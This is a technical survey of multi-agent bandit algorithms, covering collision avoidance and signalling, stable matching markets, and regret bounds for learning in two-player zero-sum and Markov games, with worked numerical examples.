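A group of M agents earns the most reward when each agent pulls a different one of the M best arms, and its regret is the shortfall from that total. Apart from collisions, the group loses reward only when an agent pulls an arm outside the best M. The relevant gap is therefore between the M-th and (M+1)-th best arms.

Suppose we add an arm D with mean 0.3 to arms A, B and C, whose means are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. In 1987 Anantharam and colleagues proved a lower bound of the Lai–Robbins type for this problem, with the M-th best arm in place of the best one. It holds even if a central controller chooses every agent's arm. The last column shows the bound at 10,000 rounds.

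| Agents | Best arms | Best reward per round | Gap that matters | Regret from the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.7 | A to B, 0.1 | 66 |
| 2 | A, B | 1.3 | B to C, 0.2 | 38 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 1.7 | C to D, 0.1 | 43 |

Two agents don't need to know whether A is better than B. Finding this out accounts for most of a single agent's regret, but it adds nothing to the pair's combined regret.

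### Why independent UCB agents collide

Suppose two agents each run the UCB algorithm as if they were alone. If they have the same pull counts and the same averages for every arm, they choose the same arm. They collide and both receive 0, so their records stay identical and they keep choosing the same arm. Discarding the rounds with collisions doesn't help, because the records still match.

Such a start is not rare. Suppose agent 1 first tries the arms in the order A, B, C, D and agent 2 in the order B, C, D, A, so that they don't collide. After four rounds, each has one reward of 0 or 1 from every arm. The agents' rewards from A match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the probabilities for B, C and D are 0.52, 0.52 and 0.58. All four match with probability 0.09. If they do, and both agents break ties in the same order, they collide in every later round and the group loses 1.3 each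 time. This alone adds about 1,180 to the expected regret over 10,000 rounds.

Random tie-breaking can send the agents to different arms only when two arms have exactly equal upper bounds. Besson and Kaufmann found in 2018 that independent UCB agents did well on average but seemed to have linear regret in some runs. Boursier and Perchet later proved that the expected regret is linear if the agents compute with infinite precision. Nobody has proved this for real computers, where rounding can create extra ties.

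Hu and Pacchiano (2025), in *Meet Me at the Arm*, simulated a variant in which each arm can serve several agents up to some capacity, and every agent on an overloaded arm receives 0. They used four agents and five arms, each with a capacity of two, and a gap of 0.5, and averaged over 100 runs. Beyond 400,000 rounds, the independent UCB agents had significantly worse average regret than the alternatives and varied much more from run to run. Hu and Pacchiano attribute this to agents with identical observations, which can become locked together. EXP3 did not have this problem because it chooses at random, and Hu and Pacchiano's own coordinated algorithm overtook EXP3 only after 600,000 rounds. An average over 100 runs is imprecise when a few very bad runs dominate it, but the pattern is what one would expect from the argument above.

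### Spreading out and sorting the arms

The usual fix starts by giving each agent its own arm. In the Musical Chairs routine, an agent without an arm pulls one at random and keeps it if there is no collision. Two agents choosing between two arms need two rounds on average. *Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) shows that N agents each find their own arm among N arms in an expected number of rounds on the order of N, even though they don't know which arms are taken.

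Agents that don't know how many others there are can estimate the number from how often they collide. If M agents each pull one of K arms uniformly at random, an agent collides with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^(M−1). With four arms, that is 25% for two agents and 44% for three.

Once the agents have distinct numbers, they can explore in rotation, each one arm ahead of the next, without colliding. They then sort the arms with two rules:

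- Accept an arm when its lower bound is above the upper bounds of at least K − M other arms. It is then among the best M, unless a bound has failed.
- Reject an arm when its upper bound is below the lower bounds of at least M other arms.

After each decision, the agents continue with the remaining arms and places. A single agent eliminating arms needs only the second rule, with M = 1.

Suppose two agents pool their data on the four arms, use the confidence radius √(2 ln T / N) with T = 10,000, and observe averages equal to the true means. After about 1,640 rounds, they have 819 observations of each arm, so they accept A and reject D. One agent then stays on A while the other alternates between B and C. After another 2,050 rounds, B and C have 1,842 observations each, enough to accept B. The regret is about 490 in the first stage and 205 in the second.

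These 695 are far above the lower bound of 38, for the same reasons as in single-agent elimination. The agents never have to rank A and B, which would take 7,368 observations of each.

Without pooling, the first stage would take twice as long. The agents would also reach their decisions at different times, and an agent that had settled on A would collide with one that was still rotating through the arms. The agents therefore need some way to communicate.

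### Communication by deliberate collision

Agents that can sense collisions can use them to send each other one bit at a time. Suppose they have agreed that agent 1 sends to agent 2 in a certain round. Agent 2 stays on its arm, and agent 1 pulls that arm to send a 1 or a different arm to send a 0. An average based on n pulls needs only about 1 + ½ log₂ n bits, because sampling error would hide any finer detail. For 410 pulls, that is six bits. If two agents exchange their averages for four arms once, it takes 48 rounds and the group loses at most 62 in reward.

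Researchers first believed that M agents without a central controller must have about M times as much regret as agents with one. Boursier and Perchet's SIC-MMAB, published in 2019, showed that such agents can match the centralized bound up to a constant by using collisions to send each other their average rewards. In DPE1, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, a single leader does all the exploring and tells the others when its estimate of the best arms changes. For long runs, DPE1's regret matches the lower bound exactly.

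Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision*, tried to share this burden with an algorithm called SynCD. Its agents communicate only when their confidence radii have shrunk by a factor β since the last exchange. They send the change in each average instead of the average itself, and leave out leading zeros. They also take turns on the accepted arms, so nobody keeps the best one. The exploration regret of all three algorithms is of order K ln T for fixed gaps, but their communication costs differ:

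| Algorithm | Who explores | Order of the regret from communication |
|---|---|---|
| SIC-MMAB | All agents | KM³ (ln(ln T / Δ²))² |
| DPE1 | The leader | K^(5/2) M³ / Δ² |
| SynCD | All agents | M³ (K ln(1/Δ) + ln ln T) |

Under DPE1 the leader's regret is of order K ln T, while under SynCD each agent's regret is of order (K/M) ln T. But SynCD's guarantee has large constants. For an arm with gap Δ, the bound on the group's regret is 32β²(β + 2) ln T / Δ. With β = 4, the value used in the experiments, this is 3,072 ln T / Δ, compared with 8 ln T / Δ for ordinary UCB.

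In those experiments, five agents chose among ten arms for 50,000 rounds in each of 20 trials. SynCD had lower group regret than SIC-MMAB and slightly higher group regret than DPE1. It had the lowest individual regret of the three, meaning the regret of the worst-off agent. But the means ran from 0.89 to 0.90 in equal steps, so neighbouring arms differed by only 0.0011. Even if all 250,000 pulls were spread evenly across the arms, SynCD's confidence radius would be 0.17, too large for its agents to accept or reject any arm. The comparison therefore mostly measures the regret caused by coordination. In a further test with other gaps, SynCD again had the lowest individual regret.

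More gaps matter when agents are active only some of the time. If one of two agents is inactive in some rounds, the other should use A, the better arm, in those rounds, so the agents again need to learn which of A and B is better. Zhou and colleagues prove a lower bound for agents that become active at regular intervals, in which each arm's contribution depends on the smallest gap that is relevant for it in any round. Their algorithm for this case doesn't yet match the bound.

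Without collision sensing, each bit takes longer to send. An agent on an arm with mean 0.7 needs eight zeros in a row before the chance of seeing them without a collision falls below one in 10,000. With a mean of 0.1, it needs 88. Hu and Pacchiano therefore have one agent, the coordinator, first find an arm with a high mean. The coordinator then signals its choice by staying on that arm until the others notice the run of zeros. Their algorithm has regret of order K²M × max(M, K − V) × ln(TMK) / Δ, where V is the number of top arms needed to hold all the agents and Δ is the smaller of the gaps on either side of the V-th arm.

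The problem is still solvable when the rewards follow no distribution. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (2026) gives a strategy with regret of order √T over T rounds, for any rewards fixed in advance, when there are fewer agents than arms. Earlier researchers had doubted that such a strategy existed, because an agent cannot tell a collision from a zero reward.

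### When the reward depends on everyone's choice

Collisions are one way agents can affect each other's rewards. More generally, the reward may depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' choices. Two agents with four options each have 16 joint actions. Nguyen, Parada and Chang (2026), in *Improved Multiplayer Bandit Algorithms for Bernoulli Rewards*, study this problem for rewards of 0 or 1, with agents that can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during the run.

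Identical records help when all agents see the same reward but not each other's choices. Every agent runs the same rule on the same data, so each can work out what the others did, and the group behaves like one agent with 16 arms. In simulations with means between 0.02 and 0.15, replacing Hoeffding bounds with KL bounds reduced regret over 100,000 rounds from about 1,900 to 250.

If the agents see each other's choices but receive separate rewards, they use elimination. When an agent's confidence intervals rule out the next joint action in the agreed order, that agent deliberately makes a different choice. All the agents see this and permanently drop that joint action.

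If the agents see neither, they can't signal at all. Nguyen and colleagues' mKL-DSEE then fixes the exploration schedule in advance:

1. At rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agents pull every joint action several times in an agreed order, so each agent knows which joint action produced each reward.
2. Until the next exploration phase, each agent plays its part of the joint action with the highest average in its own exploration data.
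3. The number of pulls per joint action grows from phase to phase, for example 1, 2, 3, and so on.

The phases grow because the agents don't know the smallest gap. After n samples, an agent's chance of a wrong choice is at most about e^(−nD), where D is roughly proportional to the gap squared. With a fixed number c of samples per phase, n is c log₂ t, and the chance of a mistake falls as t^(−cD/ln 2). The expected number of mistakes over all rounds is finite only if c is greater than ln 2 / D. For means of 0.08 and 0.05, this threshold is about 430 samples per phase. Growing phases eventually pass the threshold whatever the gap, but they raise regret from order ln T to order (ln T)².

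In the simulation, the four joint actions had mean rewards of 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. After 100,000 rounds, the agents had 136 exploration samples of each. These samples added only about 16 to the regret, although Nguyen and colleagues write that exploration dominates it at this point. The difference between the sample averages of the best two actions still had a standard error of 0.03, as large as the gap between their true means. Most of the regret therefore probably comes from agents that settle on the wrong joint action.

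### Matching markets

When several agents in a matching market choose the same arm, only one of them gets it. The usual example is an online labour platform, where each employer (an agent) learns from experience how good each worker (an arm) is at that employer's tasks. A worker with several offers takes the one they like best, perhaps the best paid, and the other employers get nothing in that round. The same worker can have different mean rewards for different employers, so each employer has to learn its own ranking of the workers.

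A matching is stable if no agent and arm would both prefer each other to their current partners. If both sides know their preferences, the Gale–Shapley algorithm of 1962 finds a stable matching. Each agent proposes to its favourite arm. Each arm keeps the proposer it likes best and rejects the rest, who move on to their next choice, until no arm rejects anyone. Of all stable matchings, this is the one every agent likes best. An agent's regret measures how far its rewards fall short of those its partner in that matching would give.

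Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019) showed in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* that one agent's small gap can lead to large losses for another agent. Suppose employer 1 gets mean rewards of 0.60 from worker X and 0.59 from worker Y, while employer 2 gets 0.1 from X and 0.9 from Y. Both workers prefer employer 1. If employer 1 mistakenly picks Y, it loses 0.01 per round, while employer 2 is left with X and loses 0.8.

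For a single agent, a tiny gap is harmless because each mistake loses little reward. Here, employer 1 needs about 19,000 pulls of each worker before its two averages typically differ by two standard errors. If the employers alternate between the workers until then, employer 2 loses about 15,000 in reward, even though it learned its own preferences within a few rounds. Regret in such markets therefore grows as 1/Δ², compared with 1/Δ for a single agent.

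Liu and colleagues first considered a central platform that assigns every agent to every arm a fixed number of times, then asks the agents for their rankings and runs Gale–Shapley once. The right number of trials depends on the smallest gap, which nobody knows. The platform can't tell from the data when to stop, because it doesn't see the rewards.

Their other method avoids this by having the agents rank the arms by upper confidence bounds in every round, but it can get stuck. Take three agents and three arms, where Z is now also an arm:

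| Agent | Its order of arms | Arm | Its order of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z | X | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | Y, X, Z | Y | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | Z, X, Y | Z | 3, 1, 2 |

The best stable matching gives every agent its favourite. Suppose agent 3 has little data on X, and its upper bound for X is higher than its upper bound for Z. It proposes to X, which rejects agent 1. Agent 1 moves to Y, which rejects agent 2. Agent 2 moves to X, which rejects agent 3, and agent 3 ends up with Z. Agent 3 never pulls X, so its upper bound for X never falls, and it makes the same proposal in every round. Agents 1 and 2 therefore get their second choices in every round, and their regret is linear.

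When a single agent pulls an arm because its upper bound is high, the pull corrects the bound. When agents compete, a high bound leads only to a proposal, which the arm may reject, so the bound may stay uncorrected. Liu and colleagues could therefore prove logarithmic regret for this method only when regret is measured against each agent's worst stable partner.

Kong and Li (2023), in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, solved both problems, without a platform and without knowing the gap. For N agents, their explore-then-Gale–Shapley algorithm has three phases:

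1. **Numbering.** All agents propose to the same arm. The one it accepts in round 1 gets number 1 and drops out, and so on for N rounds.
2. **Exploration.** The agents rotate through the arms without conflict, in blocks that double in length. After each block, an agent proposes to the arm with its own number if its confidence intervals separate its top N arms from each other and from the rest. Otherwise it sits out. When all N agents have a match in such a round, everyone knows that exploration is over.
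3. **Matching.** Each agent proposes down its estimated ranking until an arm accepts it, and stays there.

An agent needs only its top N arms because an arm that has received a proposal has a partner from then on. Once N arms have received proposals, all N agents have partners and the procedure stops. But the agent must rank these arms correctly, whereas agents in the collision model don't need to rank the accepted arms.

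After n pulls of an arm, its confidence radius is √(6 ln T / n). If all the bounds hold, the intervals of two arms separate once the gap between their means is at least four times the radius, which takes 96 ln T / Δ² pulls of each arm. Here Δ is the smallest gap between any two of an agent's top N + 1 arms, taken over all agents, so every agent has to wait for the one with the hardest comparison. The regret is of order K ln T / Δ². With two agents, two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, exploration can last until about round 524,000, but it ends around round 131,000 if the sample averages equal the true means. With a gap of 0.01, guaranteeing separation takes 13 million pulls of each arm.

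The dependence on 1/Δ² is unavoidable in general. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (2025) cites a lower bound of order N ln T / Δ² + K ln T / Δ. When there are as many agents as arms, this has the same order as Kong and Li's result, apart from a slightly different definition of the gap. *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (2020) presents an earlier method that works without a platform, but its bound grows exponentially with the fourth power of N. The algorithm did much better in the paper's simulations, which suggests that the exponential comes from the proof.

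Sometimes the smallest gap doesn't matter. Suppose worker Y now prefers employer 2, whose preference for Y is clear. Employer 2 then gets Y, and employer 1 gets X whichever worker it would rather have. This matching is super-stable, meaning stable under every ranking the agents haven't ruled out, so the employers can adopt it without distinguishing 0.60 from 0.59. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (2025) uses this idea and proves a lower bound for markets with a central platform. It measures performance by a quantity that is never negative, because some sequences of unstable matchings can give an agent more reward than its worst stable partner would, which makes its regret negative.

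## Agents that play a game against each other

In a game, the other player's choice can change the reward of every action, as when two shops' pricing algorithms respond to each other. By contrast, agents that compete for arms affect each other only when they pick the same arm. Most of the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player gains what the other loses.

In each round the row player picks one of m actions and the column player picks one of n, at the same time (m no longer counts agents). The payoff matrix gives the row player's mean reward for every pair of actions, and the column player loses the same amount. Neither player knows the matrix. After each round, both see a noisy payoff, a random draw whose mean is the matrix entry for the pair they chose. The three arms of the earlier sections become a game if their means depend on whether the column player chooses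 X or Y:

| Row player's action | Payoff against X | Payoff against Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 |

### Gaps that move and gaps that don't

If the column player always chooses X, the row player faces the same bandit problem as before, and B's gap is 0.1. If the column player always chooses Y, B is the best action and A's gap is 0.1. If the column player chooses Y with probability q, A's expected reward is 0.7 + 0.1q and B's is 0.6 + 0.3q, so B's gap is 0.1 − 0.2q when q is at most 0.5.

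A column player may start with no knowledge of the game and choose X and Y equally often, which makes B's gap zero. X is always better for the column player, so as it learns, q falls and B's gap rises towards 0.1. The row player's averages mix rewards from different stages of this learning. Suppose it tries B mostly early, when B pays 0.75, and A mostly late, when A pays 0.70. B's average is then 0.05 higher than A's, although B now pays 0.1 less.

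A and X form a strict pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. The row player loses by leaving A while the column player stays at X, and the column player loses by leaving X while the row player stays at A. The payoff there, 0.7, is the value of the game. Gaps measured at this point stay fixed:

Δ_row(i) = payoff(A, X) − payoff(i, X),  Δ_col(j) = payoff(A, j) − payoff(A, X).

In the example, Δ_row is 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C, and Δ_col is 0.1 for Y.

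The fixed gaps are useful because the moving parts cancel when one adds up both players' regrets. Measure the row player's regret in a round against A, and the column player's against X, each with the other player's choice left as it was. If they play B and Y, the payoff is 0.9. The row player's regret is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the column player's is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The sum, 0.2, equals Δ_row(B) + Δ_col(Y). This works for every pair, because the payoff they received enters once with each sign. Over a whole run, the two regrets add up to

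Σ Δ_row(i) × n(i) + Σ Δ_col(j) × n(j),

where n is the expected number of times a player chose the action. That is the regret formula for two ordinary bandits, however much the players were reacting to each other.

### Self-play with payoffs only

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, study players who see only their own payoffs and need not even know that there is an opponent. Both run Tsallis-INF, the randomized algorithm that does without gap estimates. The single-agent proof carries over, because it starts from a bound that holds for any rewards, including those that a learning opponent produces. Applying it to the sum of both players' regrets shows that each player's regret is of order

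(Σ 1/Δ_row(i) + Σ 1/Δ_col(j)) × ln T.

In the example, the sums are 10 + 3.3 + 10 = 23.3. The row player's regret also depends on the column player's gaps, because the column player's exploration adds to it. For any set of gaps up to 1/4, Ito and colleagues construct a game in which no algorithm that does reasonably well on all games can achieve regret of a lower order, even if it controls both players.

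The constants are again large. With the constant from Ito and colleagues' proof, the two regrets add up to at most 361 × 23.3 × (1 + ln T). The ordinary √T guarantee of Tsallis-INF is smaller than this bound for about the first 40 million rounds.

Many games have no pure equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours one action can be beaten, so each player should choose each action with probability 1/3. Every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium if players may randomize. Against an opponent at such a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player should be using have the same expected reward. Their gaps are zero, so the proof has no gap term to subtract for them. The regret bound is then of order √(T(a + b − 2)), where a and b are the numbers of actions that the two players use in equilibrium, plus a logarithmic term for the actions they should avoid. The value of a + b − 2 is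 4 for rock-paper-scissors and 0 for a pure equilibrium.

The √T term can still be small if the equilibrium is nearly pure. Ito and colleagues give a game with payoffs 0 and 3ε in the first row and 1 − ε and 2ε in the second. The row player should use its second action with probability 3ε. With ε = T^(−1/3), they prove regret of order T^(1/3), up to logarithms. In their simulations, with 512 runs for each length, regret grew at close to that rate.

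Low regret also brings the players close to equilibrium. The duality gap of two strategies is the total amount the players could gain if each switched to the best reply to the other's strategy, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. The duality gap of the players' average strategies over a run equals the sum of their regrets divided by T. If the game has a unique pure equilibrium, the strategies of the current round also converge, and the expected square root of their duality gap shrinks like 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors.

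### An opponent who may do anything

Self-play assumes an opponent who is trying to do well, but an opponent might play badly on purpose to confuse the learner. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* that Tsallis-INF still has logarithmic regret against any opponent if the game has a strict pure equilibrium. Regret here is how far the learner falls short of the value of the game.

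Let D be the expected number of rounds in which the opponent leaves its equilibrium action, and let d be the smallest of its gaps. Each departure gives the learner's equilibrium action a payoff at least d above the value of the game. But it also makes the learner's data misleading. With Z = Σ ln T / Δ_row(i), the regret is at most about

361 Z + 38√(D × Z) − D × d.

The opponent does the most damage with D = 361 Z/d², and the regret is then of order

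(1/d) × Σ ln T / Δ_row(i).

The learner's gaps and the opponent's gap now multiply, whereas in self-play they add. For the game above, the coefficient of ln T rises from 23 to 133.

The lower bound shows how an opponent can exploit this. Suppose the learner's first action gives a reward of 0 against the left column and 0.01 against the right one, and its second action gives −0.01 and 0.99. The first action and the left column form a strict equilibrium with both gaps equal to 0.01. The opponent plays the right column with probability 0.0088. The average reward is then 0.0001 for the first action and −0.0012 for the second. This difference is almost eight times smaller than the 0.01 gap, so the learner needs about sixty times as many rounds to detect it. If individual rewards are 1 or −1, that is about 600,000 rounds. A learner that chose both actions equally often until then would lose about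 330 in total.

Deceiving the learner lowers the opponent's payoff by less than 0.0001 per round while the learner plays correctly. Ito and colleagues use this construction to show that no learner who sees only payoffs can guarantee regret below the order of 1/(Δ_row × Δ_col), or √T if that is smaller. In their proof, the learner can't tell the game from a copy with the two actions swapped.

If the equilibrium is pure but not strict, regret of order √T is unavoidable. If there is no pure equilibrium, Ito and colleagues compare the learner with the highest payoff that a single fixed action can guarantee. Regret measured this way stays bounded however long the run lasts, but the benchmark can be very low. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it is −1, so a player who lost every round would have no regret.

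### Bounds for every cell of the matrix

A learner that also sees the opponent's action can keep a separate average reward for each cell of the payoff matrix, and the rewards in each cell have a fixed mean. However, the opponent decides which columns the learner sees.

O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2021), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, extend the UCB algorithm to this setting. After N observations of a cell, the learner adds the radius √(2 ln(2T²mn)/N) to the cell's average payoff. It then plays the mixed strategy that would guarantee the highest expected payoff if these upper bounds were the true payoffs.

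If every upper bound holds, this guarantee is at least the value of the real game. The opponent's actual choice can't push the payoff in the optimistic matrix below the guarantee. So the learner can fall short of the value only by the amount by which the upper bound of the cell it played was too high. Adding these amounts over all rounds gives

regret ≤ 1 + 2√(mnT ln(2mnT²)).

The proof counts one radius per round, but a cell's average can also be too high by a radius, so the safe version has a 4 in place of the 2. Even without that correction, the bound for a game with two actions each is about 1,800 over 10,000 rounds. The bound for EXP3, which ignores the opponent's actions, doesn't grow with n. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' simulations, the matrix method still did better than EXP3 on random games.

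Thompson sampling, which draws a matrix at random from the learner's beliefs and plays its equilibrium, can fail completely here. Suppose the learner's first action pays r against the opponent's first action and 0 against the second, while its second action pays 0 and −1. The learner believes r is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The true value is 1, and the opponent always plays its second action. Half the time the learner draws r = −1, for which the equilibrium is for both players to randomize evenly, so it plays its second action with probability ½. As a result, it gets −1 in a quarter of all rounds. It never learns r, because the opponent never plays its first action. Under the UCB rule, the upper bound on r stays high, so the learner always plays its first action and loses nothing.

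### A game on which matrix UCB reacts too slowly

*On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) shows that the √T in O'Donoghue and colleagues' bound is not just a weakness of the proof. Its example is a game that pays 2/3 if both players choose their first action, 1/3 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium each player chooses the first action with probability 1/3, and the value is 2/9.

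The opponent plays close to equilibrium for half the run. The learner then has four times as many observations of one cell as of another, so its confidence radii for the two cells differ. With the simplified radius √(ln T/N), the optimistic matrix leads it to play its first action with probability 1/3 − √(ln T/T), which is 0.03 too low when T = 10,000. The opponent then switches to its first column, and the learner loses 0.02 per round.

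The learner corrects itself as it collects observations from that column, but each one changes the radii very little. Its strategy is right again only when the counts in the column have doubled, which takes about T/6 rounds. By then it has lost about 0.05 × √(T ln T), or 14 in a run of 10,000 rounds and 170 in a run of a million. O'Donoghue and colleagues use a radius about twice as large, which doubles the loss. The loss is small, but it grows like √(T ln T) even though neighbouring cells in the game differ by at least 1/3. A single agent with gaps of that size has regret of order ln T.

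The learner can do better by responding directly to the opponent's moves. Maiti and colleagues' own algorithm stays near the estimated equilibrium and, after each of the opponent's moves, shifts its strategy slightly towards whatever does better against the column just played. If the opponent keeps favouring one column, the shifts add up and the learner earns more than the value of the game, which offsets its earlier errors. The shifts are of order 1/T per round, compared with T^(−3/2) for UCB. This gives regret of order (ln T)² when each player has two actions. In *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) proves the same order for any finite matrix, but the theorem does not specify how the constant depends on the game.

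This requires seeing the opponent's actions, because learners who see only payoffs can't avoid regret of order √T in some games with two actions per player. The benchmark also matters. External regret, the measure used for adversarial bandits, compares the learner with the best single action. It is at least of order √T in games with a fully mixed equilibrium, even for a learner who knows the matrix. Maiti and colleagues argue that it is the wrong target when players are self-interested. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can force external regret of order √T on any learner with low regret, but in their construction the opponent loses an amount proportional to T in the process.

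### Maximin-UCB

For games with a pure equilibrium, Ito and colleagues' 2026 paper proposes a simpler rule. Maximin-UCB computes an upper bound for every cell, finds the lowest one in each row, and plays the row whose lowest bound is highest. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the radius after N observations of a cell is

√((4 ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(1 + N)) / N), with δ = 1/T.

The radius holds for all counts at once. The proof uses the exponential from Ville's inequality, but averages it over λ drawn from a normal distribution instead of choosing one λ for each block of counts. The average still never rises in expectation, and it equals exp(S²/(2(1 + N)))/√(1 + N), where S is the sum of the deviations so far. Requiring this to be below 1/δ and rounding up gives the radius.

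Let v be the highest payoff that a single action can guarantee, which is the value of the game if there is a pure equilibrium. If the bounds hold, the lowest upper bound in the best row is at least v. The row that the learner plays has a lowest bound at least as high, so the cell that comes up also has an upper bound of at least v. A cell whose mean is Δ below v can therefore come up only while twice its radius is at least Δ, or about 24 ln T / Δ² times. Ito and colleagues print 6 in place of 24, because they leave out the error in the average, but the order is right:

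regret of order Σ ln T / Δ, summed over the cells below v.

In the game with A, B and C, three cells are below 0.7, by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The reciprocals of these gaps sum to 10 + 3.3 + 5 = 18.3, compared with 133 for Tsallis-INF against an arbitrary opponent.

Neither method is better on every game. Ito and colleagues give two examples, both with a strict equilibrium at top and left and a value of 0:

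| Learner's action | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 | 0 | ε |
| Bottom | −1 | −ε | −1 | 1 |

In Game 1, top beats bottom by at least 1 whatever the opponent does. Both gaps are 1, and Tsallis-INF has regret of order ln T. Maximin-UCB has a bound of order ln T / ε, because the bottom-right payoff is only ε below the value of the game. An opponent that can predict the learner's next action, as it can with UCB, can make the learner face this smaller gap by playing left against top and right against bottom. The learner then sees only payoffs with means 0 and −ε, as in a two-armed bandit with gap ε. For ε = 0.1 and a million rounds, it may play bottom about 33,000 times and lose about 3,300 in payoff.

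In Game 2 the learner's gap is 1 and the opponent's is ε (Ito and colleagues swap the two, which doesn't change their product). If ε = 0.01 and the opponent plays right 49.5% of the time, top averages 0.005 and bottom averages −0.01. A learner who sees only payoffs needs thousands of rounds to tell these apart, and the bound for Tsallis-INF is of order ln T / ε. Maximin-UCB records payoffs separately for each column. Only one cell is below the value of the game, and its payoff is −1, so the learner needs to see it at most about 24 ln T times. It is not known whether one algorithm can match both bounds.

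### One learner for both sides

Sometimes a single learner controls both players, for example to find the equilibrium of a simulated game, and can sample any cell. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) adapts explore-then-commit and arm elimination to this case, for games with a unique pure equilibrium. The paper defines the gap of a pair of actions as the row player's possible gain from changing its action plus the column player's possible gain from changing its own. In the example, the gap of A and Y is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the six gaps add up to 1.4.

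Explore-then-commit plays each pair k times and then plays the pure equilibrium of the estimated matrix until the end. If the learner knows that the gap is Δ, Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis recommend

k = (16σ²/Δ²) × ln(Δ²T/(16σ²)).

For Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, k is 1,288. The six pairs take up 7,728 rounds, and the two players' combined regret is about 1,800.

The learner can use elimination without knowing the gap. It plays each remaining pair a number of times, drops every pair from which either player could gain more than a tolerance ε by changing its action, then halves the tolerance and repeats. If the averages equal the true means, B with Y, C with X, and C with Y drop out after 146 plays each, and the other two wrong pairs drop out after about 1,400 plays each. The combined regret is about 580, a third of the regret of explore-then-commit.

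Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis prove a regret bound of order ln(TΔ²)/Δ for each pair of actions and describe it as tighter than the self-play bound for Tsallis-INF. That comparison is doubtful for large games, because their bound sums over all m × n pairs. With 100 actions on each side, there are 10,000 pairs but only 200 actions. In their simulations on games with two actions each, elimination had lower regret than Tsallis-INF over 10,000 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. But elimination controlled both players, while the two copies of Tsallis-INF each saw only payoffs.

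Thompson sampling also works when the learner controls both sides, because no opponent can then permanently keep a column from being played. In *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026) let one learner draw a matrix from its beliefs and play both sides of that matrix's equilibrium. If the real game has a unique equilibrium, the total duality gap over T rounds is of order ln T when that equilibrium is pure and √T when it is mixed. They also find the exact constant in front of √T. For rock-paper-scissors it is about 8.3σ, so with σ = 0.5 the total is about 415 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.04 per round.

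### Games with several states

In a Markov game, the players' actions in each state determine both the payoff and the probability of moving to each possible next state. An episode lasts H steps, and at each step the players face a matrix game. Each entry in the matrix is the immediate payoff plus the expected value of the next state, and the players have to learn these state values too.

Ito and colleagues place Bai and Jin's 2020 paper on self-play in Markov games, and a 2021 paper by Liu, Yu, Bai and Jin, among the work that lets each player see the other's action afterwards. The players can then keep an upper and a lower estimate side by side for every state, step and pair of actions. Working backwards from the last step,

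U = average payoff + average upper value of the next state + b,

L = average payoff + average lower value of the next state − b,

where b is a confidence radius that shrinks as the players try that pair in that state more often.

In each state, the players draw their pair of actions from a joint distribution. They choose it so that the row player can't raise the average of U by switching to a fixed action, and the column player can't lower the average of L by doing so. Such a distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the players can find one with a linear program. The state's upper and lower values are the averages of U and L under this distribution.

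Suppose all the U's are at least as high as the true values and all the L's are at most as high. Then the row player's best reply to the column player's half of the distribution can't earn more than the upper value, because U overstates every payoff and no switch improves on the average of U. For the same reason, the column player's best reply can't push the payoff below the lower value. So

duality gap ≤ upper value − lower value.

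The difference between U and L is 2b for the current pair plus the average difference in the next state, so the difference at the start of an episode is the sum of the 2b's along the way. If an episode has ten steps and b is 0.02 for the pairs that the players choose, they could together gain at most 0.4 by switching to best replies. The players can compute this bound from their own data, much as a single agent can use the optimistic gap estimate to bound its loss from committing to an arm. Pairs that the players never choose don't enter the sum, so the players needn't learn the whole game equally well.

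*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses a related argument for learners that draw a random model of the game from their beliefs. It places the expected regret of each episode between an upper and a lower estimate and bounds both. Its confidence radius is √(14 S ln(2SABKt)/N) for S states, A and B actions for the two players, K episodes, t rounds so far and N visits to a given combination of state and actions. With ten states, two actions per player and a thousand episodes of ten steps, the final radius is below 1 only for combinations with more than about 2,900 visits. The 10,000 rounds allow an average of 250 visits per combination, so the bound is not useful for a run of that length.

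A player who can't see the opponent's actions can't keep estimates for pairs of actions. In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) still prove regret of order H^(3/2) × S × √(AK) against an arbitrary opponent, ignoring logarithms, over K episodes of H steps with S states and A actions. They measure regret against a benchmark based on the value of the game, because low external regret can't be achieved in long episodes. The best earlier bound against such opponents was of order K^(2/3). With ten steps, ten states and two actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound falls below the largest possible loss after about 2,000 episodes.

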